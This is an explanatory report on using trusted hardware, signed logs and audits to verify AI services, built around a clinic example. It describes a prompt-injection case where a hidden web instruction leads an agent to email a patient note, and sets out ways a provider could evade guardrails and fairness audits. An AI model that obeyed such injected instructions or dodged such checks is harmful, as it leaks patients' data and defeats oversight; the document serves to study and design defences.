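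The user learns that this reply came through the published program, while the developer's prompts stay secret.

The researchers tested the design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. In this setup, the user has to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. The researchers tried two filters. Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta, classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki looks up factual claims on the web.

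| Task | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's reply in the Llama Guard test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Agent's reply in the Loki test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Signing took another 0.1 seconds. The times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough. The server cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic one at about 1 cent, mainly because the enclave has to keep all its software in memory and so needs a larger machine.

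Jin and colleagues also tampered with the system, changing a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. These trials tested the hashes and signatures, but not whether a harmful reply could get past the filter.

The agent's model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard both ran outside the enclave, on services that the program called. The signature therefore covers the code that makes the call and handles the answer, but not the weights that produced the answer. The program can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but that service could be running a version of Llama Guard with rounded weights, or a different model. The clinic would have to trust the service or ask it for separate evidence of what it ran.

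Even with the right weights, the filter makes mistakes. Llama Guard had a recall of 0.54 on unsafe content, so it missed 46 of every 100 unsafe examples. A reply that it wrongly passed would still carry a valid proof. Its precision was 0.59, so 41 of every 100 examples it flagged were harmless. Loki caught 81 per cent of the false answers but also rejected 39 per cent of the true ones.

These error rates come from ordinary test data, and a dishonest developer could do more damage. Because the filter is public, the developer can privately search for harmful replies that it accepts. The private agent might also bypass the filter altogether if it can run commands inside the enclave, so the researchers suggest allowing only text, such as prompts, in the private part of the system.

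For these reasons, Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They recommend that users ask for proof of a filter that experts consider good practice. The clinic would then know that the provider had run such a filter, and could look up how often that filter fails.

### One run: did the agent keep to its plan?

Suppose the clinic's agent must read a note, look up a guideline and enter a diagnosis code in the patient's file. The guideline's web page contains a hidden instruction to email the note to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent sends the email, then enters the correct code. A filter that checks only the final reply would miss the email, so the condition has to cover every action the agent takes.

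*KNOX* uses two models, a planner and an executor. The planner receives only the user's request, before the system reads any outside material. It writes a policy that lists the expected tool calls in order, the permitted system calls (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file), the privacy laws that apply, and the stopping conditions. The executor then does the work, and a monitor compares each tool call the executor proposes with the policy. For example, if the executor tries to email a stranger, the monitor blocks the email because the policy doesn't list that call, and records the attempt.

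The system produces seven kinds of signed statement.

| Statement about | What it binds together |
|---|---|
| The policy | The user's request, the laws, the permitted system calls and the resulting plan |
| A model call | The model's weights, its input and output, and the GPU's evidence |
| A check | The proposed action, the expected action, the rules applied and the verdict |
| A legal judgement | A description of the disclosure, the law, the model that judged it and its answer |
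| An interruption | The reason for stopping and the action that did not run |
| A division of work | The subtasks and the plan for each sub-agent |
| The whole run | Every recorded step, their order and structure, and the key that signed the other statements |

A hash chain connects the numbered steps, and the hardware signs the chain's last value, so the provider could not later delete the blocked email from the record without detection.

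The designers tested the monitor on up to 400 cases for each rule, using 40 simulated applications and three executor models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. It made no mistakes on unplanned tool calls, unauthorised system calls or stop conditions, as expected for checks that compare exact values. But the simulated tools returned placeholder responses and did no real work. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how often a legitimate task would have to depart from its plan, for example because the right next step depends on what a tool returns.

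The legal check is less reliable because a language model decides whether each disclosure complies with the European Union's data protection law or the United States' health privacy law. The same judge model gave different results with different executor models.

| Executor | Forbidden disclosures blocked | Permitted disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
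| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

When the judge wrongly approves a disclosure, the system signs that verdict like any other. A regulator can verify which model gave the verdict and what information it received, but has to test the judge separately to find out how often it is right.

The evidence about system calls is also incomplete. The monitor can't detect calls that a tool makes internally, and by itself it prevented only 74 per cent of unauthorised system calls in a test of 100 cases. Filters in the operating system stopped the rest, but the hardware's signature does not show that the system had installed those filters for a particular run. The designers suggest adding the filters to the hardware's measurements, but have not yet done so.

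With all the checks on, the running time rose by at most 0.42 per cent, excluding the slowdown from the trusted hardware and the initial hashing of the weights.

Some harmful runs contain the same actions as honest ones. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated organisations whose agents worked in offices such as admissions and financial aid. In one attack, a single request collected private data from two offices to build a profile of someone. An ordinary task might need the same data from the same offices, so any rule that blocked the attack would also block honest work. The system stopped this attack in 31 per cent of trials with no defences and in 32 per cent with every blocking rule switched on. Nguyen and Husain therefore let all such requests through, including honest ones, and flag them for review.

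### Many runs: does the service treat groups alike?

A static fairness certificate, such as the zero-knowledge proof in *FairZK* (2025), describes a fixed model but doesn't show which model makes the decisions. A provider that knows the audit data in advance can also cheat. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues engineered training data so that a model scored over 99 per cent in an accuracy audit but under 30 per cent on fresh examples of the same kind. They rated two fairness systems, FairProof and OATH, as resistant to forged data, but both need continued checks while the service is running.

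FairProof gives each client a certificate about the client's own case. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, define fairness for a patient x\* by a distance ε:

if distance(x, x\*) ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x\*).

Here f is the model's decision, and the distance ignores sensitive attributes, such as language. Under this condition, any patient who resembles x\* in all other respects gets the same decision, whatever language they speak. To find ε, the provider calculates, for each possible language, how much the other attributes could change before the decision changed. The smallest answer is ε. Proving the exact distance takes a lot of computation, so the provider proves a lower bound on it.

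This condition compares one patient's decision with decisions about other patients, so it is also a hyperproperty. FairProof can check it without anyone else's records because the proof uses the committed weights, which determine what the model would decide for every similar patient.

The certificate does not cover approval rates, though. If the model gives lower scores to patients from certain districts, and most Portuguese speakers live in those districts, every patient could have a good certificate while Portuguese speakers got far fewer scans. Clients also have to check their certificates against the same published commitment, or the provider could use a different model for each of them. Yadav and colleagues leave publishing that commitment outside their system.

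FairProof tested its method on tiny networks with two to eight neurons per hidden layer. On a credit dataset, each certificate took about 70 seconds to produce. The paper says the method may be impractical for very large models and suggests checking only the final layers.

OATH instead measures approval rates over the decisions a service has actually made. In the design that Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, describe, the provider first commits to a model and proves that it treats the groups similarly on a dataset of the provider's choice. Each decision then takes three steps:

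1. The client and the provider jointly generate a random number, and the client sends a signed query.
2. The provider runs the model and signs the query, the random number and the decision.
3. The client checks the signature and sends the auditor a hash of the same three items.

At audit time, the provider commits to all its records and proves in zero knowledge that the two groups' approval rates differ by no more than a public limit. The protocol then selects ν records at random from each group. For each of these, the provider proves that the committed model gives the recorded decision and that the record matches the client's hash. The auditor learns the size of each group but sees neither the model nor the queries.

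To change the measured gap by ε, the provider has to falsify at least a fraction ε/2 of the records in one of the groups. The chance of catching it is therefore at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν.

With 3,800 records from each group, a provider that shifts the gap by one percentage point escapes with a probability of about 5 in a billion. (One passage in the paper gives this figure for 1,000 records per group, but the formula gives about 0.7 per cent in that case.)

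Each client waited about a quarter of a second for a response. For logistic regression, a simple statistical model, auditing 7,600 records took about 83 minutes on a laptop. For a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimated an average of 9.7 seconds per decision.

Equal approval rates may be the wrong goal if one group has a greater medical need for scans. OATH also has a version for error rates, but it requires knowing the correct decision for every patient. The clinic may never learn whether a patient who was refused a scan needed one.

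The guarantee also depends on the clients. Franzese and colleagues assume that clients describe themselves truthfully, that nobody creates fake ones, and that the client, provider and auditor do not collude. A provider could easily use fake clients to hide a disparity. If it had approved 600 of 1,000 English-speaking patients and 400 of 1,000 Portuguese-speaking patients, it could invent another 334 Portuguese speakers and approve them all. This would raise that group's approval rate from 40 to 55 per cent, even though the committed model made every decision.

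### The missing refusals

The provider could get a similar result by leaving records out. Suppose it withholds 300 of the refusals to Portuguese speakers.

| Group | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: English speakers | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| B: Portuguese speakers, all records | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| B: Portuguese speakers, 300 refusals withheld | 400 | 300 | 57% |

The gap falls from 20 percentage points to about 3, which is small enough to be due to chance. All 1,700 remaining records are genuine. The committed model made every decision, and every signature is valid.

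Random checks are good at finding false records but can't detect that records are missing. If the provider had instead relabelled 171 refusals as approvals to reach the same 57 per cent, a check of 40 random records from group B would have had a more than 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Because the provider withheld refusals, the auditor could check all 1,700 remaining records and find no errors.

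OATH prevents this as long as every client sends its hash. The auditor would then hold 2,000 hashes, and the provider would have to account for all of them. But if the provider supplies the clinic's software, it could program it not to send hashes for refusals. The provider could also attach invalid signatures to refusals, because under the published protocol a client stops before sending the hash if the signature check fails. The clinic would notice the bad signature, but the auditor would hear about it only if the clinic complained.

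If trusted hardware numbers each decision with a counter and signs the number, the auditor will see that 300 of the numbers from 1 to 2,000 are missing. The auditor can then assume the worst, that all 300 were refusals to Portuguese speakers. That brings the rate back to 40 per cent, so the provider would gain nothing by withholding those decisions.

If the 300 withheld decisions were the most recent, however, the remaining numbers would run from 1 to 1,700 without a gap, so the auditor has to request the current count from the hardware, using a fresh nonce. The provider could also restore the machine to an earlier state and reuse some numbers, or run two copies and hide one copy's records. The counter doesn't include decisions the provider makes outside the trusted hardware.

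*KNOX* numbers the steps within a run, but its evidence does not include a count of the runs. If the host shuts down the process midway, the whole record of that run is lost. A provider that controls the host could therefore stop any run that was going badly and show the regulator only the others. The regulator could prevent this by issuing each test task itself and treating a missing record as a failure.

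Signed receipts give clients their own evidence. In OATH, the provider signs only when it returns a decision, so a clinic whose request goes unanswered has nothing to show the auditor. A receipt issued when the request arrives would cover that case. Receipts help only if clients keep them and someone compares them with the provider's records. The clinics would also have to be independent of the provider, since a clinic owned by the same company might agree to discard its receipts.

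An append-only log can reveal omissions even if only some clinics check it. The provider puts its decisions into a Merkle tree and publishes the root, and each clinic can ask for proof that its own decisions are included. If 300 decisions are missing and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being checked, the chance that somebody notices an omission is about 95 per cent.

This works only if the provider can't predict who will check. It could still show one root to the clinics and another to the auditor, so they have to compare the roots they receive. (Developers can use similar public logs to record software versions.)

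A log that the provider keeps to itself offers much less protection. In Nguyen and Husain's system, a signed hash chain reveals later edits and deletions from the middle of the log. But deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter log that still verifies, so the deletion goes undetected unless an outsider has kept a later hash. The provider also holds the signing key, so it could rebuild the whole log without the refusals before anyone else had seen it. Nguyen and Husain have not built a public version.

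Even a complete public log contains only the requests that clinics make. If clinics learn that the service usually refuses Portuguese speakers, they may start sending only their most urgent cases from that group. That group's approval rate would then rise, although the model would be treating these patients no better than before.

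## How can an audit before deployment be tied to later responses?

Suppose the clinic holds two documents with valid signatures. One is an audit report showing that a model scored 91 per cent on the test notes. The other is a statement from trusted hardware that a model read this patient's note and returned the code for pneumonia. The clinic also needs evidence that both documents concern the same model.

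If the auditor tested the exact file that the provider now serves, both documents contain the same hash, and the clinic only has to compare them. But providers often change the file in between, for example by rounding the weights. That changes the hash, so the clinic needs a third document to connect the other two. With the hashes shortened to four characters, the chain might look like this:

| Document | What it binds together |
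|---|---|
| Audit | Model 4f2a, the test code and data, and the score of 91 per cent |
| Conversion | Model 4f2a and its rounded version, b81c |
| Response | Model b81c, the patient's note and the code for pneumonia |

Now suppose the provider rounds the model on its own machines, produces no conversion document, and tells the clinic that b81c is the rounded version of 4f2a. That may be true, but b81c could also be the cheaper model that is only 80 per cent accurate. Checking the signatures would not reveal which model it is, because the audit is still correct about 4f2a and the response is still correct about b81c.

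As with Laminator's scripts, a conversion document helps only if somebody has read the program that produced it.

Even an accurate conversion document shows only where the rounded weights came from. The clinic can conclude that the code came from a rounded copy of a model that scored 91 per cent. If rounding lowers the score by three percentage points, the copy would score 88 per cent even though all three documents are genuine. The provider could avoid this uncertainty by having the auditor test b81c itself.

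### An audit that neither side can see into

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of such a chain. They designed it for a provider that won't reveal its weights and an auditor that won't reveal its test questions, since the provider could train the model on them. It has three stages:

1. **Preparation (optional).** A TEE generates an encryption key, and the hardware attests the key together with the TEE's software. The provider checks this evidence and sends its encrypted weights. The TEE rounds them, hashes both versions and signs the two hashes.
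2. **Audit.** The provider sends the encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the measurements. It publishes the overall result and a signed statement in a public log.
3. **Use.** Another TEE downloads the earlier statements and includes them in its own attestation. It loads the provider's model and shuts down if the hash is wrong. The user checks the attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The TEE returns the reply and signs the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit result together.

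The user can later compare this last statement with the log to confirm that the reply came from the audited model. If the reply was harmful, the user can show the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

The statement does not record the sampling settings. The researchers ran their multiple-choice test at a temperature of 0.25. Unless the measured software fixes the temperature, a provider could pass an audit at that setting and then serve customers at 1.0. The published pseudocode also omits the result from the data that the hardware signs at the audit stage, probably by mistake, because the main text includes it. A provider that built the system from the pseudocode could attach any score to a genuine signature.

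The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, rounded to 4 bits, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors. The researchers sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, XSum for summarising, and ToxicChat for harmful requests. They also ran the rounded model on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and the 16-bit model on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

| | 4-bit, enclave | 4-bit, no enclave | 16-bit, GPU |
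|---|---|---|---|
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for an ordinary processor outside an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12).

A single audit would still be affordable. Generating a million tokens would cost $58 instead of $1.20 and take more than six days instead of about 80 minutes. This would be too slow for serving customers, since a 500-token explanation would take four and a half minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version for confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

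Some of the difference in MMLU scores probably comes from rounding, but the GPU version also had a different context size. Chance also affected the scores, since the 4-bit model scored only 48.6 per cent in another run without an enclave.

These differences matter because the protocol lets an auditor test the rounded model, which fits in the enclave, while the provider serves the full one. Schnabl and colleagues consider the audit a valid approximation in this case. But the signed response then presents the rounded model's score as the full model's, which would have understated the full model's accuracy here. The toxicity rates differ by only one reply in 500, which is too little to show whether rounding made the model safer or more harmful.

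To avoid relying on Amazon alone, the researchers suggest repeating each stage on several kinds of TEE, so that each party can choose which evidence to believe. But this would put the weights and test questions in more places, and a flaw in any one TEE could leak them.

### Recording each step of a model's history

Before serving a model, a provider might fine-tune its weights on clinical notes, adjust them again after an evaluation and then round them. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that records each of these steps, starting with the preparation of the training data.

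Atlas hashes every file that enters or leaves a step. When the step ends, Atlas signs a record of it with a key generated inside a TEE. Each record also contains the hashes of its inputs' records, so a verifier can trace the finished model back to the training data.

A verifier can specify who may carry out each step and in what order, so the clinic could require that the audit come after the last change to the weights. If the provider fine-tuned the model after the audit and recorded this, the clinic would see that the steps were in the wrong order. If the provider fine-tuned the model without using Atlas, the new weights would have no record.

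Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Atlas made training less than 8 per cent longer. They describe their performance tests as preliminary and say attesting GPUs and other accelerators remains difficult. The verifier must also trust whoever runs the log to keep the right reference values in it.

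### Who supplies the reference values for a secret system?

Anyone can hash a public model, but the clinic can't hash a closed one. If the provider supplies the hash, the clinic can tell when the model changes but learns nothing about its quality. If an auditor tests the model and signs its hash, the clinic also knows which model the audit describes.

The serving code needs a reference value too. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) discusses ways to support that value, including open-source code, reproducible builds, and endorsements from the developer, outside reviewers or the wider community.

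A reproducible build produces an identical program file every time someone compiles the same source code. Ordinary builds may differ, for instance because the compiler inserts the time or a folder name. With a reproducible build, an auditor can read the source, compile it, and check that the resulting file's hash matches the server's measurement. Without this check, the provider could show the auditor one program and run another. If the source is secret, the clinic has to rely on the auditor's signature, because it can't repeat the check itself.

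The same idea could replace the conversion document. If the rounding program always produces the same output, an auditor with access to both models can run it again and compare the hashes without a TEE.

The provider could still send the clinic a reference value that no other customer has received, for a version of the software that keeps copies of the notes. The clinic's checks would all succeed. If the clinic accepts only versions listed in a public append-only log, the provider has to list that version where auditors and other customers can see it. Certificate Transparency, now the standard way to monitor the certificates that identify websites, uses logs for a similar purpose.

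A log entry does not mean that anyone has examined the software, but a doctor could easily take "publicly logged" to mean "approved". *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), a later version of *Confidential Computing Transparency*, includes a user study. Participants felt more comfortable with more transparent systems, but some had misconceptions about what transparency meant.

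### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built Private Cloud Compute to run AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The system's main purpose is to prevent others, including Apple's staff, from reading the user's data. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish the measurements of all code running on the servers in an append-only log. Apple also publishes the software for each production version and the source code of some important parts.

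Before sending a request, the user's device checks the server's certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware. It then compares the server's attested measurements with the releases in the public log. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that pass these checks can read it. If no server passes, it sends nothing. The clinic's software would need to do much the same before sending a patient's note.

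Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software after adding a release to the log. A device may therefore send data to a version that outsiders have not had a chance to examine. If researchers later find that this version leaked data, Apple can't remove its log entry without detection.

Apple also gives outsiders a financial reason to look for flaws. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, it offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on its servers and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks on users' requests.

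None of these checks measures the quality of the answers. Apple's research tools let outsiders run a copy of the server software, but only with "demonstration models", so the results would not show the accuracy of the models in daily use. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls for security, processing integrity and confidentiality in the system that prepares the servers for use (*Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls*, 2026).

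A clinic using such a service would therefore need a separate accuracy audit and a way to connect it to the served model. Apple protects model files from tampering in the same way as code, but its 2024 description of the public log mentions only code. Some settings may also change after a server starts. The contents list of Apple's security guide, as copied by the website ConductAtlas, includes properties and downloaded files that manage a running server's behaviour. The clinic would need to know whether the attestation covers these properties and files.

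*OpenPcc* (2026) objects that Apple both operates the service and makes the chips that are supposed to keep Apple out. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a newer arrangement that partly answers this objection. Some requests now run on Google's cloud, using Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. For parts that could leak users' data, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers.

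Apple also keeps an append-only list of the Google hardware it uses, which could help expose quotes from an unlisted machine. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026.

### Which updates should void an audit?

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that models may change more often than auditors can examine them. Other parts of a service, such as its prompt, can change even faster. The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026 lasted four days.

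If every update voided the audit, the clinic would rarely have a valid one. But an audit that survived every update would soon tell it very little. A sensible rule would depend on whether the update could change the model's replies:

| Update | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned weights | Repeat the full audit |
| Rounded weights | Test the rounded model |
| New hidden prompt, filter, temperature or routing rule | Test the complete service again |
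| Rewritten serving code | Compare replies before and after, and investigate any differences |
| Security patch for the operating system | Review the patch and approve the new measurement |

For the last two rows, the auditor could compare replies generated by software that adds numbers in a fixed order. As with random checks on responses, if the replies matched for all 300 notes tested, the auditor would have 95 per cent confidence that the update affects fewer than 1 per cent of similar notes. The tests should also vary the number of simultaneous requests, since one of Anthropic's bugs appeared only with certain batch sizes.

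If the auditor accepts any update that lowers accuracy by no more than half a percentage point from the previous version, ten updates could reduce accuracy from 91 to 86 per cent. The auditor should therefore compare each new version with the one originally audited.

Encryption keys can help enforce these rules. In NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a guide to running models in confidential virtual machines, the weights stay encrypted outside the machine. A new driver or inference server changes the machine's measurement, and someone has to approve the new measurement before the machine can get its production keys again.

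If the auditor controlled that approval, unapproved software could not decrypt the audited weights. The provider could still run its own copy on other servers, but the clinic would not accept those servers' measurements. Because the weights are stored separately, the clinic would also need to check their hash.

### Withdrawing an old report

An auditor may have to withdraw a report whose signature is still valid. For example, the test questions might have leaked into the training data, or an attacker might have stolen the hardware key that signed the result. The auditor can't delete the report from an append-only log, and so has to cancel it by adding a later entry.

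The clinic then has to find that later entry. In Attestable Audits, the TEE downloads the audit statements when it starts. If the provider's server started on Monday and the auditor withdrew the report on Tuesday, the server would still include the withdrawn report in its evidence on Wednesday. The provider could also show the clinic an old copy of the log.

To prevent this, the auditor could sign a statement each day confirming that the report is still valid. The clinic would then rely on a withdrawn report for about a day at most. However, it would have to decide what to do when no confirmation arrives. If it stopped the service, a network fault at the auditor could interrupt it for every patient.

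Daily confirmations would also help when a provider returns to an older model, perhaps because it is cheaper to run. If that model has a genuine audit, the clinic's checks would still accept the model unless the auditor has withdrawn the old report or let it expire.

A stolen hardware key is harder to deal with because it casts doubt on every report signed with it. The log shows when each report appeared, so the clinic could keep those from before the theft. If nobody knows when the theft happened, the auditor would have to repeat the tests on other hardware.

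### Would this work only for a few critical systems?

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* argues that verifiable audits of this kind will suit only a few critical systems, because every evaluation and every response must run in an enclave, which takes considerable extra computing power. The prototype's 48-fold overhead supports that view. But later measurements on confidential GPUs found far smaller performance losses, from less than 15 per cent on well-configured servers to about 63 per cent in a less favourable test. Apple's service also shows that a large company can attest the servers that handle ordinary consumer requests.

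For most customers, availability is now the more immediate problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that two large services for hosted models, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, do not offer inference inside a TEE through their APIs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attesting workloads on AI chips still needs research and development before regulators can depend on it.

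Expert review may be harder to scale than computing power. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent at least 85 person-days examining Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud service that extends the AI features of mobile devices. That much work would take one reviewer at least 17 working weeks, and a provider that updated its software weekly would release 17 new versions in that time. Reviewers could save time by examining only the changes, but they would still have to decide which changes could affect the replies.
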